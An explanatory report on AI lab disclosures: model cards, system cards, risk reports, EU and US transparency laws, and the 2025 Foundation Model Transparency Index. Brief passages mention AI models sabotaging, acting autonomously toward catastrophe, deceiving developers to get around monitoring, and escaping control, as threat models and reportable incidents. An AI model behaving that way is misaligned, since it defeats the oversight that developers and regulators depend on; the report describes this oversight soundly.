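# What AI Labs Disclose: Technical Reports, Model Cards, Evaluation Data and Licences

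## What AI labs publish about their models

AI labs usually publish documents about the models they release, ranging from a few paragraphs on a download site to safety reports of two hundred pages. Some labs also let anyone download the model itself, and a few release the data and code behind it. Customers, researchers, regulators and journalists rely on this material because most of them have no other way to learn how a developer built a model or how well it works. Nearly all of it comes from the developer, who decides which tests to run and, within the limits of the law, which results to publish.

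### Models and the ways to reach them

Most of these models are large language models, programs that take in text (and often images) and produce text. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A large model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, train it further and examine what happens inside it.

A developer can sell the use of a model without releasing its weights. It runs the model on its own or a partner's computers and offers an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests and receives answers. Customers see only the model's inputs and outputs.

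"The model" usually refers to more than one version, because developers save many versions during training. A snapshot is a version that the developer does not change after naming it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes snapshots taken throughout training, and also a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Anthropic used an early snapshot of the helpful-only version for several of its bioweapons tests, because a model that refuses the questions scores below its real ability. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, so its score applies only to the snapshot tested and the conditions of the test. A benchmark is an evaluation with a standard set of tasks, which lets people compare models.

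Outsiders can use a closed-weight model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whatever else the developer withholds. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and intermediate versions. People commonly call both downloadable kinds "open source", but a researcher who has the weights without the data can find out only what a model does, not what it learned from. For both kinds, a licence sets what a downloader may lawfully do with the files. Documents are also part of an open release. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for judging how complete a release is, includes a card describing the model and another describing the data, both under licences that let others reuse the text.

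### Datasheets and the first model cards

The standard forms of documentation go back to two proposals from 2018. One of them, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), took its model from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Datasets had nothing comparable. The paper sets out questions in seven groups that follow a dataset's life cycle: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The questions include who paid for the dataset, whether the people in it consented and can withdraw, and how much the crowdworkers earned. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because the questions were partly meant to make creators think before they collected anything. They also did not intend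 a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains, though later readers tend to forget this.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) did the same for trained models. The team, most of whom worked at Google, presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. They complained that systematic errors in commercial systems were discovered only after release, when the people affected reported them. Joy Buolamwini, for example, had found as a graduate student at MIT that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to look for such failures before release and publish what they found in a nine-section record of one or two pages.

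| Section | What the developer fills in |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, its date, version, type and licence, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses it rules out |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and surroundings (such as poor light) that may affect performance |
| Metrics | The measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them, and the uncertainty in them |
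| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and any preprocessing |
| Training data | The same detail where possible; otherwise at least how the data divide among groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for factors in combination |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, foreseeable harms, and steps taken against them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything left over, such as groups missing from the test data |

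The quantitative analyses were the most important part of the proposal, because an average can hide a failure that affects one group. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combined groups, and explained why with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The women the company hired were white and worked as secretaries, and the Black people it hired were men and worked in the factory. Emma DeGraffenreid, a Black woman, had no chance at either job, but the judges reasoned that a company that hired many women and many Black people could not be discriminating against Black women.

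"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a smile detector that shows how one overall accuracy figure can hide differences between groups. When the detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of real smiles among men overall than among women. A second sample card covers two versions of a classifier that rates online comments for toxicity. The early version did badly on comments containing words like "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did better, so the paper calls for a new card with every release.

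Model cards became widely used. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, adopted them, and *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) describes them as the primary way developers tell users what they need to know. It also reports that developers write mostly about capability and reliability and tend to skip fairness, although the inventors of model cards cared most about results by group. Datasheets are still recommended too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that organisations admit no training dataset to their registers without one.

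### From the model to the system

A model card covers one model, but a product often contains several, surrounded by filters, rules and people. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common comparison of the model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car to go anywhere.

A card for a single model does not fully explain a product like Instagram, where several models together decide the order of posts in a feed. The same image classifier might help remove harmful content in one place and recommend holiday photos in another, so its card alone would not show how the product uses it. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed the system card, an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how the system uses people's data. Meta's first system card covered feed ranking. In *System Cards, a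 new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), Meta acknowledged that a card goes out of date because the system changes constantly, and that too much detail could help attackers. *Instagram Feed AI system*, a current Meta card written for ordinary users, was updated in June 2026.

OpenAI used the same name, "system card", for something closer to a safety assessment, publishing one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and a much longer one for GPT-4 in March 2023. In the *GPT-4 System Card*, the "system" means the model plus use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4, with few safety measures, against the version it launched, and brought in more than 50 outside experts to probe for dangerous behaviour. It reported measured gains, such as a score 19 percentage points higher than its previous model's at avoiding false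 statements about the world. It also admitted that it had cherry-picked the sample outputs to illustrate particular harms, so readers cannot use them to judge how common those harms are.

In current usage, which follows OpenAI's, a system card is a long document that covers a deployed model, its safeguards, its safety tests and the decision to release it. Anthropic's two releases from September 2026 show why the safeguards have to be included. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1, which is on general sale, has extra safeguards that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those blocks for Mythos 5.1, which is available to vetted organisations. A dangerous-capability score for Mythos 5.1 measures what the weights can do, while a score for Fable 5.1 is closer to what the public will encounter. Anthropic marks which one it tested.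 The system card runs past 200 pages, with one paragraph on the training data. It covers weapons risks, hacking, harmful requests, the safety of AI agents, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's own possible welfare, and general ability.

### Technical reports and risk reports

A technical report is a paper by the developer on how it built a model and how the model performs. It is structured like a research article and covers the model's design, data, training method and benchmark results, though developers differ widely in how much they disclose about how they built the model. It is mainly for people who build or compare models, whereas a system card is for people deciding whether a model is safe to release or use. Both can appear in the same file. OpenAI (2023), for example, attached the GPT-4 system card to its technical report, after the appendix.

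In a risk report, the newest of these documents, a developer assesses all its models and argues how likely they are to cause severe harm. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial of the format. It concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company did not have to write it, since the model in question fell short of the threshold in its policy (Anthropic, 2025).

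Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, now commits the company to a risk report every three to six months. Each report must set out the threat models (the specific ways a model could cause disaster), the evidence about what the models can do and tend to do, the protections in place, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also releases a system card with each model, which amends the argument between reports. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the 186-page August 2026 report, explains that the report covers three threat models: misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

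Nobody enforces these labels. Anthropic lists its system cards under the heading "Model cards" in its developer documentation. Google mostly publishes model cards, and Microsoft puts similar material into transparency notes. Section names vary even more: *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) counted 947 in the cards it studied, with usage information under 97 different headings. So it is safer to go by a document's contents than by its title. It is also safer to note the date of the copy, because labs can revise a card after publishing it. Anthropic (2026), for example, revised its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, correcting the stated alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" and fixing a wrong description of how it had graded one benchmark.

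### Who uses the documents

Customers read these disclosures to decide whether to buy a model and how closely to supervise it. A hospital, for example, needs to know which uses the developer rules out, how often the model errs on the kinds of questions the hospital will ask, and what the model's known weaknesses are. With this information, it can add its own filters or have a person check the output at the risky steps, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out. There is some evidence that users of open-weight models read model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards and found a moderate effect on downloads.

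To compare models and repeat experiments, researchers need the exact snapshot, the prompts, the scoring rules and the uncertainty in the result, details a customer might skip. Regulators need the same information from every developer in a form they can compare. They also need to know when a model changes, but Mamirov and colleagues found that developers rarely update the documents after major model updates.

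Journalists need findings they can explain and quote, but they are poorly placed to check them. OpenAI's candour made possible Vice's critical 2022 story *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*, which took its examples from the company's own documentation of DALL·E 2. The prompt "CEO" produced images of men in business suits who looked white, and "nurse" produced images of women. Mitchell and colleagues also intended model cards for people adversely affected by a model's decision, who might use them to seek a remedy.

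### Claims, evidence and the means of testing

People use the word "transparency" for three acts. A developer can publish a claim, such as that its model is not dangerous in a particular way. It can publish the evidence for the claim, including the methods, the results, and the cases that went badly. It can also give outsiders the means to test the claim, which may include the weights or API access to a fixed version of the model, the test questions, the scoring code, and permission to use them.

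Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. As evidence, it published outside specialists' ratings of the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, and one of the chemists gave it a 0. Anthropic also described an exercise in which general biologists, working with the model and people skilled in using it, competed against teams that included plant disease specialists. The best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Because Anthropic published this result, readers can weigh it against the company's conclusion and may become less sure of that conclusion.

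But no reader can repeat the work, because the participants mostly used a helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic does not release for obvious reasons.

That excuse is weaker for ordinary benchmark scores, but the gap remains. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or private grading methods, others on very large amounts of computing power or on settings that the public API does not offer. Simula's researchers found similar limits in system cards from OpenAI and Google.

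A developer may also put a model's weights on Hugging Face with a card of only a few short paragraphs. Anyone with the hardware can then test the model, but with little documentation to start from.

Mitchell and colleagues recognised early on that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that any standard format could prevent misleading results, and wanted outside audits and adversarial testing as well. For their own toxicity card, the test sentences were open source and the classifier was a public service, so an outsider could run the sentences through it. But the training comments were proprietary, so the outsider had to take the developer's word for what they contained.

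## Working out what must be published, and when

Model cards began as a voluntary proposal. As of December 2026, two laws require AI labs to publish information about their models: the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The AI Act covers a wide range of models, but the only document it requires every developer to publish is about training data. The American laws cover only very large models, and the test results they make public are only about catastrophic risks. Neither approach requires labs to publish the results by group that Mitchell and colleagues wanted.

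| Law | What the public sees | What only the regulator sees | What business customers see | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation; for the most advanced models, reports of serious incidents | The model's capabilities and limits, if they build it into their own products | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
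| California SB 53 | A safety framework; a report with each new model | Summaries of the risks from a lab's own use of its models; incident reports | Only the public documents | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same as in California | The same as in California, plus a registration statement | Only the public documents | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

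### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can serve as the basis for many products. The rules bind the "provider", the company that puts the model on the market. Every provider must keep technical documentation, tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties began on 2 August 2025, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report on the Act's enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later.

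Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", have additional duties. They must evaluate the model, run adversarial tests (organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it), reduce the risks they find, secure the model against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission has in mind dangers such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. A provider of an ordinary model, by contrast, could comply with the Act without publishing any test results.

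Independent experts drew up a Code of Practice to help providers comply with the Act, and the EU published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. Signing is voluntary and gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies, but does not exempt it from the Act. Providers that refuse to sign can show compliance by other means. The EU has a separate voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, with more than 180 signatories, so a claim that a company "signed the code" could refer to either.

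The provider of a model under a free and open-source licence, such as a university that openly releases a small model, may skip some of the documentation if the model meets certain conditions. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a company that releases the weights of one of the most advanced models must produce all the documentation, whatever the licence.

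Models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period, so whether a provider is late depends on the release date of the particular model.

### The training-data summary

The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. The document offers a "common minimal baseline" for what providers must make public. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary should help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the template requires a list of the websites that supplied the most data. A newspaper that suspects a lab of training on its archive can therefore look for its own site in the list, though a small blog will probably not be included even if the lab trained on it.

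The best evidence on how the template has worked comes from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. With support from Mozilla, they devised a way to grade the summaries, based partly on quality standards for software, and applied it to five that developers had published. Four passed, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The summary for Apertus, an open model from Swiss AI, got top marks throughout, and the one for Hugging Face's SmolLM also passed comfortably.

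As of March 2026, the leading developers OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary in the required form, though some companies had offered a paragraph or two about training data in other documents. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can write a good summary, rich labs can too. Their argument is convincing about the workload, but the labs also face different risks. A developer that already publishes its training data reveals nothing new by summarising it, whereas a closed lab may reveal something useful to competitors or to copyright holders who might sue. Blankvoort and colleagues themselves attribute the growing secrecy to competition and liability. They also suspect that the labs were exploiting a gap in the law. The duty had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

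That gap closed on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information the same month. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. In the other, the Office told more than 30 companies to supply detailed training summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law. These companies had not published the summaries or joined informal talks with the Office.

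The Commission has not named the recipients. Even if it did, a lab's absence from the second group would not prove it had published a summary, because a lab could also avoid that group by joining the talks.

A provider that ignores a request, or answers it misleadingly, risks the full fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A request does not mean that a company has been found to have broken the law, and in October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48. Customers can also start the process, because a firm that builds on a model has a right to complain to the AI Office if it never received the documentation it was owed. The office has opened a reporting channel for such firms, along with tools for complaints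 and whistleblowers.

### California and New York

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the whole act, and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* gives the current text of the section on publication. The act binds "frontier developers", those who train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations or start training one that they intend to reach that level. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Investment does not count as revenue, so a start-up could use investors' money to train a frontier model and still not be large.

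Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or at the same time. The basic report is little more than a label:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on use

A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can put these in a system card or model card. The act sets no minimum length for the summaries and does not require it to publish the test questions or prompts, so a lab could comply with a document far shorter than Anthropic's 200 pages.

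SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The law does not require developers to disclose how often a model gets drug doses wrong, which a hospital might want to know.

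Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It covers ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from the lab's own use of its models. Developers must review the framework every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

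Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Examples include a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These summaries and reports are exempt from the public records law. From 2027 the Office will produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents.

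A developer may redact its public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although statements that were reasonable and made in good faith have a defence. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty. Only large developers are liable to pay it, so smaller frontier developers must publish but face no fine if they fail to.

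New York's law follows California's closely, often word for word. The governor signed it in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, from the New York State Senate, uses the same definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk, and requires the same public documents. A lab that already publishes what California requires will have little to add, although New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles each risk.

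The deadlines and paperwork differ more. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew the registration every two years, and, if privately held, name anyone who owns 5% or more of the company. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

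National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the state has already opened its registration portal and that current guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the confidential summaries of internal risks. On 17 November 2026, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the state review the labs' frameworks.

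Illinois has a similar law that takes effect on the same day as New York's, but large developers will not need a framework until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From then on, they will also need a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of the audit within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Some labs will have auditors before 2028, because six companies have agreed to hire them under a voluntary White House accord.

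### Voluntary promises and missing cards

Before these laws, the main public obligations were promises. In July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies pledged at the White House to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the best existing model. Each report would cover safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. In October 2023, companies including Google committed to a G7 code that asks them to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses.

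At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to be open about how they run safety evaluations and how outsiders help assess risk. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit, but they were supposed to share more detail with their home governments. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compare these promises with Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

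Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, advertising it as its most capable model yet. On 2 April a spokesperson told *Fortune* that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the launch. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that Google called any suggestion that it had broken a promise "inaccurate". Google still described the model as a "preview" and said that a fuller technical report would come with the final version.

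Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have adopted a policy of withholding the results until the full release. The public record does not show which explanation was right, but neither helped the people already using the model, which Google was also offering widely to American college students at the time.

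OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1, released the same month. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. That argument is reasonable under the wording of the White House pledge. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and its evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which it would have withheld the model. Kahn and Nolan point out that outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

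With GPT-5.4 Pro, the difficulty was deciding whether it was a separate model at all. OpenAI released it on 5 March 2026 alongside GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the system card covered only Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a colleague (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, searched for published safety tests of Pro and found none. They had noticed the problem after accidentally spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version. Pro's score was surprisingly high, and there were no published safety results to compare it with.

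Mahajan and the colleague later corrected their post. Pro is probably the same model as Thinking, with extra software that runs several lines of reasoning and picks the best answer. Pro versions had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro in 2025. The post quotes no reply from OpenAI. A commenter inferred from OpenAI's earlier documents that the company regards a Pro version as safe if the underlying model is safe.

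This argument has some merit, because a determined user could ask the Thinking version the same question many times and select the best answer. But in its card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported running its biology tests on the Pro version as well, because the extra computing could raise scores and the model was already near a danger threshold. Mahajan and the colleague did not think GPT-5.4 Pro was likely to cause a catastrophe, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards, but they objected to having no results to judge by.

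### What counts as a frontier model, a new model and a release

California and New York define a frontier model by training compute, regardless of whether the lab has a better model, so OpenAI's reason for leaving out GPT-4.1 would not work there. The total includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training in which the model gets rewards for good answers). If a lab used 8 × 10^25 operations in the original run and another 3 × 10^25 afterwards, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would put the model over the threshold. But neither state requires the lab to publish the total, so an outsider who finds no report may be unable to tell whether one was due. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

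The same two laws require a new report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but they don't define "substantially". A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides. This gives the lab considerable freedom, although it can be fined for breaking its own rule. If GPT-5.4 Pro is only Thinking with software around it, OpenAI hasn't retrained the model and could argue that the card for Thinking was enough. But a reader comparing the products would see two names, two prices and different scores. Labs must also decide whether a change is substantial whenever they alter a model after release.

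The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about what counts as a release. In both states, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Neither state makes an exception for previews as such, and a lab would struggle to describe a product offered to students across the country as mainly an evaluation. Publishing the weights also counts as deployment. On the ordinary meaning of the words, deployment also includes giving a model to selected customers for their own work, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.1.

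A lab's own use of a model does not trigger a public report, so its staff could work with a new frontier model for months before one was due. During that time, unless there was an incident to report, California would receive only periodic summaries of the lab's risk assessments, which the public has no right to see.

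## Describing how the model was built

Apart from the training-data summary that the EU requires, most of what the public knows about how labs build models comes from technical reports, which are voluntary. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, points out that when documentation is sparse, the work of assessing risks shifts from the developer to the buyer.

### What a technical report can cover

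A lab that fully describes its training data names the main sources and says whether it obtained each one by crawling the web, buying a licence, paying people to write new text, or generating text with another model. It also gives the amount of data and the mix of languages and subjects. If the lab names its crawler, the program that collects web pages, website owners can block it. Publishers can check whether the lab used their archives, and customers can guess where the model will be weak. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), that the data behind its reasoning model R1 were mostly Chinese and English. A Finnish company should therefore test R1 in Finnish before relying on it.

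Labs also filter the data, for example to remove duplicates, spam or personal information. A description of the filters helps readers interpret test scores. DeepSeek deleted any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a question or answer from its benchmarks, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek admitted that the filter misses paraphrased questions, so scores on benchmarks released before 2024 could be too high. Readers who know this can give more weight to newer tests.

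People write, correct and grade some of the training data. A report can state where they live, what they earn, what protections they have and what instructions they follow. Unions and journalists can compare the pay with local wages. The instructions show which of a model's habits came from its makers. DeepSeek's R1, for example, reasons at length in the first person before it answers. DeepSeek explained that human annotators had rewritten early examples of the reasoning in a conversational style because users found it more engaging, and warned that the style might lead people to trust the model more than they should. Without that explanation, a user could easily mistake the tone for a sign of human-like thought.

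Figures on computing help outsiders estimate what a model cost, judge whether a law like California's covers it, and check the developer's arithmetic. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. It trained R1 on the same number of chips for about 80 hours, or 41,000 chip-hours. Preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours, for a total of 147,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that cost $294,000.

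The $294,000 figure is right but easy to misread. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives the cost of making the model as $300,000 under its headline, but the article adds about $6 million for the base model that DeepSeek started from. The $294,000 also excludes salaries and the preparatory experiments on a smaller model. IBM gave a more useful breakdown to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Its small Granite model cost about $10 million, of which the final pre-training run accounted for only $2 million. Processing the data cost twice as much as that run.

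The architecture is the model's internal design, including the number of weights and how they fit together. Outsiders can use it to work out what hardware the model needs. R1 is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only some of the weights. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, so it needs much less computation than a model of the same size that uses every weight, though it still needs enough memory to hold all 671 billion.

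The same figures can be used to estimate training compute, which neither California nor New York makes labs publish. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active weight per token. R1's base model has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. That is roughly a thirtieth of the threshold for a frontier model in both states.

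Training usually has several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning. If a report describes each stage, other labs can try the method and researchers can trace where an ability came from. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after its last stage. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so GPT-4 seems to have got its exam skills from pre-training. A report should also name any other model whose outputs went into the training data, because the new model may have picked up its mistakes.

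Developers can also publish how much energy and water training used and how much carbon it emitted. Meta put the emissions from training Llama 4 at 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent by the "location-based" method, which counts the emissions of the local power grid. By the "market-based" method, which gives Meta credit for the clean electricity it buys, the figure was zero.

### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

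Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the best-known AI companies on how much they disclose. In 2025, they scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these indicators, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects afterwards.

In spring 2025, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their flagship models, and seven agreed. The researchers wrote the reports for six others that they thought too important to leave out, searching websites, code repositories and model cards by hand and with an AI agent. They did not score the remaining ten. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

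Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Company | Flagship model | Score out of 100 | Weights | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Open | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Closed | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Open | Company |
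| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Closed | Index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Closed | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Closed | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Closed | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Open | Index team |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Open | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Open | Index team |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | Closed | Index team |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Closed | Index team |
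| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Closed | Index team |

The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14.

Companies were most secretive about training data, computing and what happens after release. On average they earned 15% of the points for basic properties of the data, such as its size and languages, 25% for how and how much people use the model, and 26% for computing. By contrast, they earned 69% for their rules on acceptable use. Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on all 34 indicators on resources. Ten of the 13 companies published no figures for energy, carbon or water. The developers whose models used the most computing, by outside estimates, disclosed the least about it.

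IBM was the only company to name its suppliers of licensed data. It was also the only one to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to recreate it, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). IBM, Writer and AI21 sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products and so have reason to ask questions. This probably helps explain the three companies' high scores, though Amazon also sells its models to companies and scored only 39.

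The scores are a rough guide. Disclosing an organisation chart counts for as much as disclosing the size of the training data. A company can also earn a point without giving a figure if it says it doesn't have the information and names the supplier that does or, in most cases, if it explains that a contract forbids disclosure. The scores are based on companies' written statements rather than an inspection of what they did.

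### Why the average fell

Much of the fall from 58 to 40.69 comes from changes to the Index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones, making several stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a very general description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

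The mix of companies changed too. In 2024 the Index covered 14 companies, all of which had volunteered and written their own reports. In 2025 only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to take part, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The seven volunteers averaged 54, close to the previous year's 58, and the six companies that did not volunteer averaged 25. Of the nine companies that appear in both years, seven scored lower and two scored higher. Their average loss works out at about five or six points, on a test that was harder in 2025.

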